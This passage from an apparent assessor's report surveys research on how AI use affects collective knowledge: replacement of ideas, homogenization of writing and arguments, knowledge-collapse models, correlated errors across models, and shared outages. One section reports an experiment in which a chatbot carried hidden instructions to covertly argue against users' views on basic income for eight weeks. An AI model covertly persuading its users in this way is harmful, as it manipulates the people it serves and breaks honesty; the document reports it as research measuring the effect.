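The fish models depend on a known route from eggs to adults. Anyone who wants to turn an experiment on chatbot users into a claim about what a society knows needs a similar account of how beliefs, skills and ideas last, and researchers have not agreed on one. The closest equivalent of the population growth rate, λ, is replacement. Every year some of the people who hold an idea forget it or die, while others learn it. If a fraction *s* of the holders keep the idea for another year, and each holder is matched by *F* new ones, then

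λ = *s* + *F*

The idea spreads when λ is above 1 and fades when λ is below 1.

Suppose that some gardeners know a rare cause of curled tomato leaves, with *s* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.15, so their number grows by 5% a year. If people then take 40% of their gardening questions to chatbots that mention only the common causes, *F* falls to 0.09 and λ to 0.99. The number of gardeners who know the rare cause then shrinks by 1% a year, although the chatbots may be right about nearly every plant. This decline happens whenever such chatbots get more than a third of the questions. If chatbots get 40% of the questions but mention the rare cause half as often as a gardener would, λ is 1.02 and the knowledge keeps spreading. These numbers are hypothetical, and measuring real ones would require asking people every year what they know and where they learned it.

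Unlike animals, facts can survive in a library when nobody alive knows them, just as plants can survive as seeds in the soil.

Density dependence has counterparts too. As essays become more alike, an unusual one stands out, and editors or teachers may reward its author, which brings back some variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect. AI made people's stories more alike whether the researchers rewarded technical quality or originality, but less so when they rewarded originality. The researchers express this compensation as a fraction, which is 0 if the reward changes nothing and 1 if it cancels the AI's effect. Similarly, the surviving larvae in a pond may make up for some or all of the dead. In other groups, the effect is reversed. A forum with few members has few answers to offer, so it attracts even fewer members.

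Without measurements of replacement or compensation, inferring effects on society directly from experiments on individuals can mislead in three ways. An effect may be smaller for the group than for individuals, a small average shift may greatly increase the number of people at the extremes, and each person may gain while the group loses.

### Effects that shrink on the way up

Software development makes it easy to see an effect shrink, because each stage can be counted. Developers write lines of code, save them in batches called commits, ask colleagues to review the changes in a pull request and eventually package a release for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers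 who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately. The table gives the output of developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive coding agents and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
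| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links: people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and they cannot do so much faster than before. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor stand-in for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If a stage combines AI output *X* and human effort *H* with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

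output = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Starting from *X* = *H* = 1, doubling AI output raises the total by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of AI output would raise it by only 26%, because human effort has not changed.

The gain shrank again between release and use. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not yet discovered them. They also warn that software is far ahead of other fields in using AI, so the same percentages may not apply elsewhere.

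Harm can shrink in the same way. If a chatbot puts an error into a reporter's draft, an editor may remove it before anyone else reads it. But this protection depends on the editor, who may also use AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, where an earlier analysis had found that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. Those reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Some of the difference may arise because reviewers who rely on AI differ from those who don't. Even so, an assessor should not assume that people check work as they did before AI.

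Experiments on persuasion show an even steeper drop. AI appears highly persuasive in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Smithsonian magazine reported another experiment in which voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported one US presidential candidate. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. But these researchers made sure that the persuasive conversations took place.

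Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left that to chance. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary assistant. Others used one with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some participants with the ordinary assistant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

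The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on such a vote.

Part of the gap arises because many participants never saw the hidden arguments. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one persuasive argument by only 51 percentage points, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. After adjusting for this, the effect on people who did see an argument is about 0.068, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention may persuade less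 than a sustained discussion. The passages that mentioned basic income had a median length of 54 words per hidden conversation and 212 words in the open one. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, before it had time to fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.168, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A fairer comparison would probably still show a large gap, but less than tenfold.

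The experiment also differs from the harm that would worry an assessor of public knowledge. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other, so its effects would partly cancel out in a whole population, whereas a company that pushed everyone the same way would shift the average. The subject also seldom came up by chance, but someone who asks a chatbot whether antibiotics cure flu has raised the subject herself and wants the answer. The open conversation may be the better guide to how accurate such beliefs become. Companies also have a reason to avoid hidden campaigns, since participants with the hidden instructions rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

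### Small shifts and the extremes

A small average effect can mean a large change at the extremes. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads and found that the whole distribution was higher in London. Heredity might explain why one civil servant had higher pressure than his colleague, but not why dangerously high pressure was so much more common in London. Rose concluded that the causes of individual cases and the causes of a population's rate of illness are separate questions, and that a study within one population can miss a cause that has shifted everyone in it.

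Suppose that people's skill at judging medical claims follows a bell curve, and that relying on chatbots lowers everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations. Nobody would notice such a small change in a friend. But the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, or about 660,000 more people in a country of 50 million adults. The relative increase is larger further out, and the share more than three standard deviations below the old average would nearly double, from 0.14% to 0.26%. Even the 0.034 shift that Velez and colleagues measured would enlarge the group more than two standard deviations below the old average by about 8%, if it moved everyone equally.

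That condition is doubtful for AI, because the same tool often affects people differently. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers. If AI helps the weakest and holds back the strongest, the average moves and the spread shrinks. The table shows how much difference this makes, with all distances in the original standard deviations.

| | Before | Average falls by 0.2 | Average falls by 0.2 and spread shrinks by 10% |
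|---|---|---|---|
| Share below −2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Share above +2 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

With the narrower spread, the number of people with very poor skills does not change, while the number with exceptional skills falls by two thirds. A survey of average skill would give the same result in both cases. Whether the loss at the top matters depends on the endpoint. It would matter greatly if public knowledge depended on a few people who notice errors that everyone else misses.

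There is some evidence of this kind of compression in opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who let it write much of the text. But participants chose how much to use it, and people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

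### When each person gains and the crowd loses

Suppose that 10,000 people each estimate a quantity, such as how many jobs a new factory will bring, and that their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each person's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is 100. Because independent errors mostly cancel, the mean squared error of the crowd's average is 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01.

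Now everyone consults the same AI, whose answer is off by 2, and gives it 30% of the weight. Each person's own error shrinks to 70% of its former size, and everyone takes on 30% of the AI's error. If *w* is the weight on the AI, *b* its error, σ the standard deviation of people's errors and *n* their number, then

each person's mean squared error = (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²*b*²

the crowd's mean squared error = (1 − *w*)²σ² ÷ *n* + *w*²*b*²

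For each person this gives 0.49 × 100 + 0.36, or about 49, so the AI has halved everyone's error. For the crowd it gives 0.0049 + 0.36, or about 0.36, which is 36 times what it was before. The second term, 0.36 in both equations, barely matters to an individual, but it does not shrink as the crowd grows because everyone shares the same part of the AI's error.

| People in the group | Error of the group's average without AI | With AI |
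|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

Any group of up to 141 people, such as a committee of ten, does better with the AI, and larger groups do worse. No trial on individuals, however large, could detect this. With this weighting, an individual would benefit even if the AI were off by 23, more than twice the typical human error, while the crowd of 10,000 would benefit only if the AI were off by less than 0.24.

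Grimmett reports the same worry in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article for the University of Southern California. It covers an opinion paper in which computer scientists and psychologists argue that chatbots could reduce humanity's collective wisdom by standardising how people think. The calculation supports this argument only under certain conditions. It assumes that people's errors were independent to begin with, but people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. If everyone already overestimated by 3, an AI that overestimated by 2 would improve the crowd's estimate, reducing its squared error from 9 to about 7.3. The calculation also assumes a process that averages what people think, as a market or a vote roughly does, but many decisions rest with one person. Finally, it assumes a single AI. Several AIs with unrelated errors would do less damage,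 though different models sometimes make the same errors.

Scientific research may be a real example of private gain and collective loss. In their study of 41.3 million papers, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers, a pattern that holds in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Papers that build on AI research also engage with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to data, because AI is most useful in areas that already have plenty of it.

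The conflict is less certain than it appears from these figures. Researchers who use AI write more papers, and three times as many papers could cover more ground in total even if they are slightly more clustered. Scientists who adopt AI may also have been more ambitious already, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI are more novel and more often cited, by an amount that depends on how the researchers use it. This finding is compatible with clustering, since each paper can contain something new while the papers as a group concentrate on the same subjects.

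### Evidence that ideas are growing more alike

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is the largest summary of experiments, combining 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI against people working alone. The studies covered ideas, designs and creative writing, and measured similarity with text-analysis software or human judges. The pooled increase in similarity was 0.334 standard deviations in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would exceed one from unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

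An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations, but it combined only six measurements. The newer figure is more reliable, though it averages over quite different tasks. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and a weaker one when they listed creative uses for an everyday object. A town that asks residents for ideas about its buses may therefore lose more variety to chatbots than a poetry competition would.

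Most of these experiments lasted for only one task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers also found a small effect in comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons rest on few studies, and something other than AI may have changed in the same years.

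Public argument is closer to epistemic degradation than creative writing is. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by invited writers in 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others wrote about religious ritual or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

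Kim and colleagues then asked the models to make their answers as different as possible. Each model recovered only about half of the human arguments, but all five together recovered 74%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. Rare arguments, like the gardeners' rare diagnosis, are therefore the most likely to disappear, though the models together could produce most of them.

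Two features of the design make the contrast larger than it would be in ordinary life. Newspaper editors have reason to invite writers who disagree, so the human essays are probably more varied than the opinions of typical readers. The 3.4% also depends on reducing each model's answers to one representative argument, which removes any variety among them. More importantly, Kim and colleagues compared essays by people with essays by machines. A person who drafts an essay with a chatbot may reject its argument, and the study did not measure how often people do.

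Abdulhai and colleagues came closer to this question by studying editing. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. They asked three models to revise the first drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that went in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. In one case, a grammar edit removed the "perhaps" from a student's claim that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. However, the students never saw the models' revisions, and some might have refused them.

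Code submitted to programming contests has become more alike in style without a comparable loss of variety in ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) describes submissions from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Entrants increasingly chose 42 as the arbitrary starting number for generating random values, and their code became more alike in its wording, but the paper reports no comparable loss of variety in their approaches. A society loses more when its ideas become uniform than when its wording does, so an assessor whose endpoint is the variety of knowledge should measure ideas separately from style.

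### Disputes over measuring sameness

Many of these studies, including the one of scientific papers, use embeddings, which represent each text as a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers then average the similarity of every pair of texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that this average can depend more on the texts' length than on their content. The average similarity of a large set is almost exactly the squared magnitude of its average vector, so anything the texts have in common raises it. With some models, longer texts have more similar directions whatever their subject.

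Liu and Shu tested this on an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. The study had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed far less. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. Average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, a rise eight times as large as the change reported after 2022, although the comments were the same.

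Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. In the embedding measure, this appeared as variety that grew and then suddenly stopped growing, which looked like an effect of AI. When the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group or month, the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. After they corrected for length, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The two groups had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, but the convergence stopped before ChatGPT appeared.

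Liu and Shu also found that a common remedy, subtracting the average vector and rescaling, can reverse a real effect. They recommend comparing texts of similar length and running the random replacement as a check, which takes little extra work. The problem is most serious in studies that follow online text over years or compare texts of unequal length, and least serious where researchers kept lengths equal, so it does not refute every study of homogenization. The pooled effect of 0.334 may partly reflect this problem, but nobody can say how much without reanalysing the 19 studies.

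The choice of statistic matters even without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each of their 750 metaphors compared time to and calculated the effective number of comparisons with the formula ecologists use for the effective number of species in a community. A forest in which one species makes up nearly all the trees has an effective number close to 1, even if it contains a few specimens of 20 others. The metaphors had an effective number of 6.2. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and when the researchers kept only the answers that gave one, the number fell to 1.9. The variety users get from the same models would therefore differ greatly depending on whether they choose from several metaphors or accept a single one.

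Tapan Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided both problems by asking 105 models for single words and counting exact matches. Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Asked for any word at all, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also compared the models with people, a comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing from the earlier work. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had records of what people say. This is good evidence that the models are more alike than people in simple choices. Like the similarity of the metaphors, the concentration of answers measures exposure, so it does not show what happens to people's own ideas.

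### Knowledge collapse as a model

The most worrying prediction about public knowledge is that narrowing will feed on itself. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, adopt the term "knowledge collapse" from earlier work by Peterson for a progressive shrinking of the information available to people. It is best treated as a model, whose conclusion is only as good as its assumptions:

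- **AI offers a narrower range than the sources it replaces.** The evidence is fairly strong. Peter and colleagues cite a study in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than a basic web search.
- **People use AI in place of other sources.** Chatbots are easier to use than libraries, but people may also consult them in addition to what they read already.
- **People adopt what the AI tells them.** The effect of a passing mention is very small, and that of a direct conversation is large.
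- **The narrower record shapes the next AI.** Developers train models on public text, but they also select and filter it.

Peter and colleagues add that some narrowing is desirable, because models should give fewer false or abusive answers. They therefore developed a method for identifying the topics a model loses. They asked models thousands of times for solutions to climate change, sorted the answers into 48 topics and compared each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. An assessor could use a list of the lost topics to consider whether they were mistakes or neglected possibilities. The researchers also found that a model trained specifically on climate questions preserved a broader range of topics.

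A mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, shows how much depends on the assumptions. It concerns style, not ideas. Each writer has a preferred style *r*, the AI has a style *q*, and *c* is the pressure to conform, between 0 and 1. With every round of use, the writer moves part of the way towards the mixture

(1 − *c*)*r* + *c* *q*

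Writers settle at this mixture, so the final difference between any two of them is 1 − *c* times the difference between their preferences. With a pressure of *c* = 0.3, 70% of that difference remains. Writers become identical only if *c* = 1.

If developers keep retraining the AI on what its users write, and everyone is under the same pressure to conform, the AI's style drifts towards the average of the writers' preferences. In this model, the differences between writers still settle at 1 − *c* times their original size, so the feedback loop changes the common style without further reducing variety. AI systems that adapt to each writer can also preserve variety.

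Thejaswi and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect too much conformity. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity and perhaps approval, but does not consider what readers lose when one more distinctive voice disappears. Each writer can make a sensible choice, yet together they can conform more than is good for the group. The researchers tested the model only in synthetic simulations, so it shows that this could happen but not that it has happened.

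The reassuring result about the loop depends on people's preferences staying fixed. If writers have no preferred style to return to and move 10% of the way towards the AI's style in each round, their differences fall to about a tenth of the original after 22 rounds. The same may happen to ideas if people who have read enough AI answers come to find the common answer natural. Dolan reports that in a few of the studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, people's work remained more alike on new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Longer experiments of this kind would show whether people's own preferences are changing.

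## Assessing failures that strike many users of the same AI at once

A narrowing of ideas takes years, but uniformity can also cause damage in a single season. In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 16% of the US corn crop, a loss worth about $8 billion today. The disease had been minor in the United States until a new race of the fungus appeared that was especially damaging to corn with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait inherited through the part of the cell outside the nucleus. An estimated 85 to 90% of the corn grown that year carried the trait.

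Seed companies liked the trait because plants with it make no pollen. To produce hybrid seed, a company has to stop one parent line from fertilising itself, which workers had done by pulling off the tassels by hand. When breeders adopted the trait, nobody knew it would make corn vulnerable. A farmer who bought seed from a different company than her neighbour gained little protection, because both companies probably used the trait.

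*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful advance, and that public research helped to end it after one year. Textbooks often blame it instead on breeders who ignored the dangers of uniform crops. The case is useful to an assessor even if the paper is right, because each field had looked healthy for years and the danger came from the number of fields that shared one component.

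Sockeye salmon in Alaska's Bristol Bay are the opposite case. Several hundred separate populations breed in the rivers and lakes around the bay, and each fish returns to its birthplace. Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity* reports that males that breed in deep lakes grow high humps, while males in shallow streams, where a hump would attract bears, stay slim, and that some fish spend one year in fresh water and others two. Conditions that ruin one population may therefore suit another. Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, found that the yearly returns varied 2.2 times less than those of a single uniform population would. They estimated that with a uniform population the fishery would close every two to three years, instead of about once in 25. Ecologists call the stability that comes from this diversity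 the portfolio effect, after the practice of spreading investments.

Having many populations does not guarantee a portfolio effect. In 2008 managers closed the Chinook salmon fishery of California and southern Oregon for the first time in its 157 years, although salmon still bred in many rivers of California's Central Valley. Carlson and Satterthwaite, in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, found that returns to different rivers had risen and fallen together more closely in the last 25 years of their records than in the first 25. Dams had cut off breeding grounds, and hatcheries had mixed fish from different rivers until the autumn populations were genetically indistinguishable. The Sacramento basin also produced about ten times as many fish as the San Joaquin basin, so adding the San Joaquin rivers to the total reduced its variation by only 2%.

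Something similar happened in the Snake River basin in the north-western United States. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, report that more than 90% of the basin's Chinook populations became more synchronised over 40 years, while hatchery production grew. The Bristol Bay populations showed no such trend. As well as counting suppliers, an assessor of AI therefore needs to know how much of the market each one serves and whether their products fail at the same times.

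### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose that 1,000 institutions use AI and that each has a failure on 1% of days. On an average day 10 of them fail, whether or not the failures are linked. The links change how much the number varies from day to day. If *n* institutions each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, then

variance of the daily number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

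The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing *n* by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent institutions that would show the same variation relative to their number.

| Correlation between any two | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
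| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 55 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding institutions hardly helps, because a million of them would also behave like about three independent ones. By the same arithmetic, about five equal and independent salmon populations would produce the 2.2-fold reduction in variation seen in Bristol Bay, so the hundreds of populations there are far from independent.

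The correlation does not describe the worst day. Engineers who practise probabilistic risk assessment describe it with a common-cause model, which divides failures into those that affect one institution and those that affect all. Suppose that a tenth of each institution's failures are shared by all of them. All 1,000 then fail together about once in 1,000 days. On the other days about 9 fail, with a standard deviation of 3, as they would if nothing connected them. If all failures were independent, a day with 30 or more would come less than once in 10,000 years.

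An assessor who watched these institutions for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no shared failure. In that case, her records would show 9 failures a day instead of 10, so the connected system would look slightly safer than an unconnected one. Comparing her records with the normal operating range, which ecologists use to judge whether a population has changed, would not alert her either. Average failure rates cannot reveal this harm, so an assessor has to find out what the institutions share.

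### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If every institution used one model, the shared component would be obvious. It is harder to judge how much protection institutions gain by buying different models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses this for software, where one AI system may write a program and another check it. For any two systems,

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails + covariance

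The covariance between two systems' failures is positive when they tend to fail on the same cases. This can happen even if the systems share no components, because some cases are hard for every system. Suppose that two unrelated systems each fail on 1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones, and that half of all cases are hard. Each fails on 10% of cases overall, so multiplying their failure rates predicts that both will fail on 1% of cases, but both actually fail on 1.8%. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate by the predicted one, which gives 1.8 here. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a shared origin raises the ratio further.

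*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, it compares 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. For the 71-model leaderboard, a regression predicts 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models can become more alike while their number stays the same, like the rivers of the Central Valley.

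Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong option that people who err would probably choose too. The figures show that the models' errors are far from independent, but not whether this is because the models share an origin or because they find the same questions difficult.

The same problem affects a study of forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

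Part of that correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An unexpected outcome therefore gives all the models similar errors. If two forecasters picked their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions where half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. A fair comparison with people would apply the same calculation to human forecasts on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault.

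Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He used 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but he found no detectable effect once he accounted for both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

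Software allows a stricter test, because researchers can run the same program on a million inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions often failed together. Engineers had hoped that separately written versions would fail independently, so that a majority vote among them would hide nearly every fault.

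In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one mistake that appeared across agents and languages. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

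Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, because it removed faults that only one program had. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of any group could outvote. Voting did not remove shared faults, and about a third of the groups still failed, about 416 times each, probably because two of their three programs contained the circle mistake.

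Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit in a study of 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

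Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked which differences between models matter. In ecology, species that do the same job, such as pollinating a crop, protect an ecosystem only if they respond differently to a shock, which ecologists call response diversity. To look for an equivalent in models, the researchers collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs, as a computer compresses files. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than separately. After adjusting for length and the characters used, the researchers scored how differently two models construct their answers.

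The researchers then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs with a higher structural score gave the same wrong answer less often. The correlation was modest, at −0.22, and weakened to about −0.12 when the researchers used better software to control for differences in what the answers meant. Those differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held the structural score constant. Groups of five models chosen for their structural differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, against 12.7 for equally able groups, a reduction of about a tenth. The researchers suspect there was little diversity to choose from, because developers use similar data and methods.

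All these results come from tests, and nobody has yet measured how often AI systems in working hospitals fail on the same patients. But the results do rule out treating a second supplier's system as an independent opinion.

### Rejected by everyone, sold by everyone

In hiring and lending, shared errors cause every institution to turn away the same people. Researchers call this "outcome homogenization," and the pymetrics study measured it in real screening records.

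*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way such failures arise. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants belongs to a group of well-qualified people with an unusual background, perhaps because they trained abroad. If a company builds its screening model from 1,000 past applications, there is a 37% chance that none came from this group, and the model may then reject all its members. If five companies each collect their own 1,000 applications, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.37<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.7%. If they share one set of 1,000 applications, it is 37%. Each company's model is equally good in both cases, so an audit of any one company would find no difference.

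The way to reduce shared failures depends on their cause. If a model's mistake comes from chance events during training, such as the random order of the examples, companies can train separate models on the same data, and many of the mistakes will differ. If the mistake occurs because the data lack examples from some group of people, retraining on the same data does not help, and companies need to add data from that group.

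Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each company uses AI to rank the same applicants for similar jobs and interviews the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all used one model, the same 75% would be left out every time. When each company picked one of 20 models at random, the share with no interview fell to about 20%. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan's objection that a missed interview need not mean a lost job still applies.

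In finance, AI can cause harm by leading many institutions to act alike, even when its advice is correct. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. If a hundred funds use a model that correctly advises selling a falling asset, each would be right to sell if it sold alone, but selling all at once could turn the fall into a crash. Hospitals that give the same correct diagnosis do no such harm. Assessors can therefore concentrate on shared errors in medical AI, but in financial AI they have to check whether institutions act alike even when the advice is correct. The board also listed dependence on a few service providers as a separate weakness.

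### Shared errors and shared outages

Dependence on one provider can make many institutions lose a service together, which is a different failure from giving the same wrong answer.

| | Shared error | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Systems run normally and are wrong on the same cases | Systems stop at the same time |
| Usual source | Common training data, model or specification | Common data centre, network, supplier or update |
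| When people notice | Perhaps after months | Within minutes |
| Protection | Checks of a different kind, such as fixed rules or unaided staff | Spare capacity and practice in working without the system |

Hospitals can share AI outages without sharing AI errors, and vice versa. Those that run different models in the same data centre share outages but not necessarily errors, while those that run copies of one model on their own computers share its errors but not each other's power cuts. Buying a second model helps little against an outage when both suppliers rent the same servers. A manual backup procedure doesn't help against an unnoticed error, because nobody will know to start it. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because hospitals that all make the same mistake won't see the differences in their results that would otherwise give them a reason to investigate.

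Outages that come close together may not share a cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

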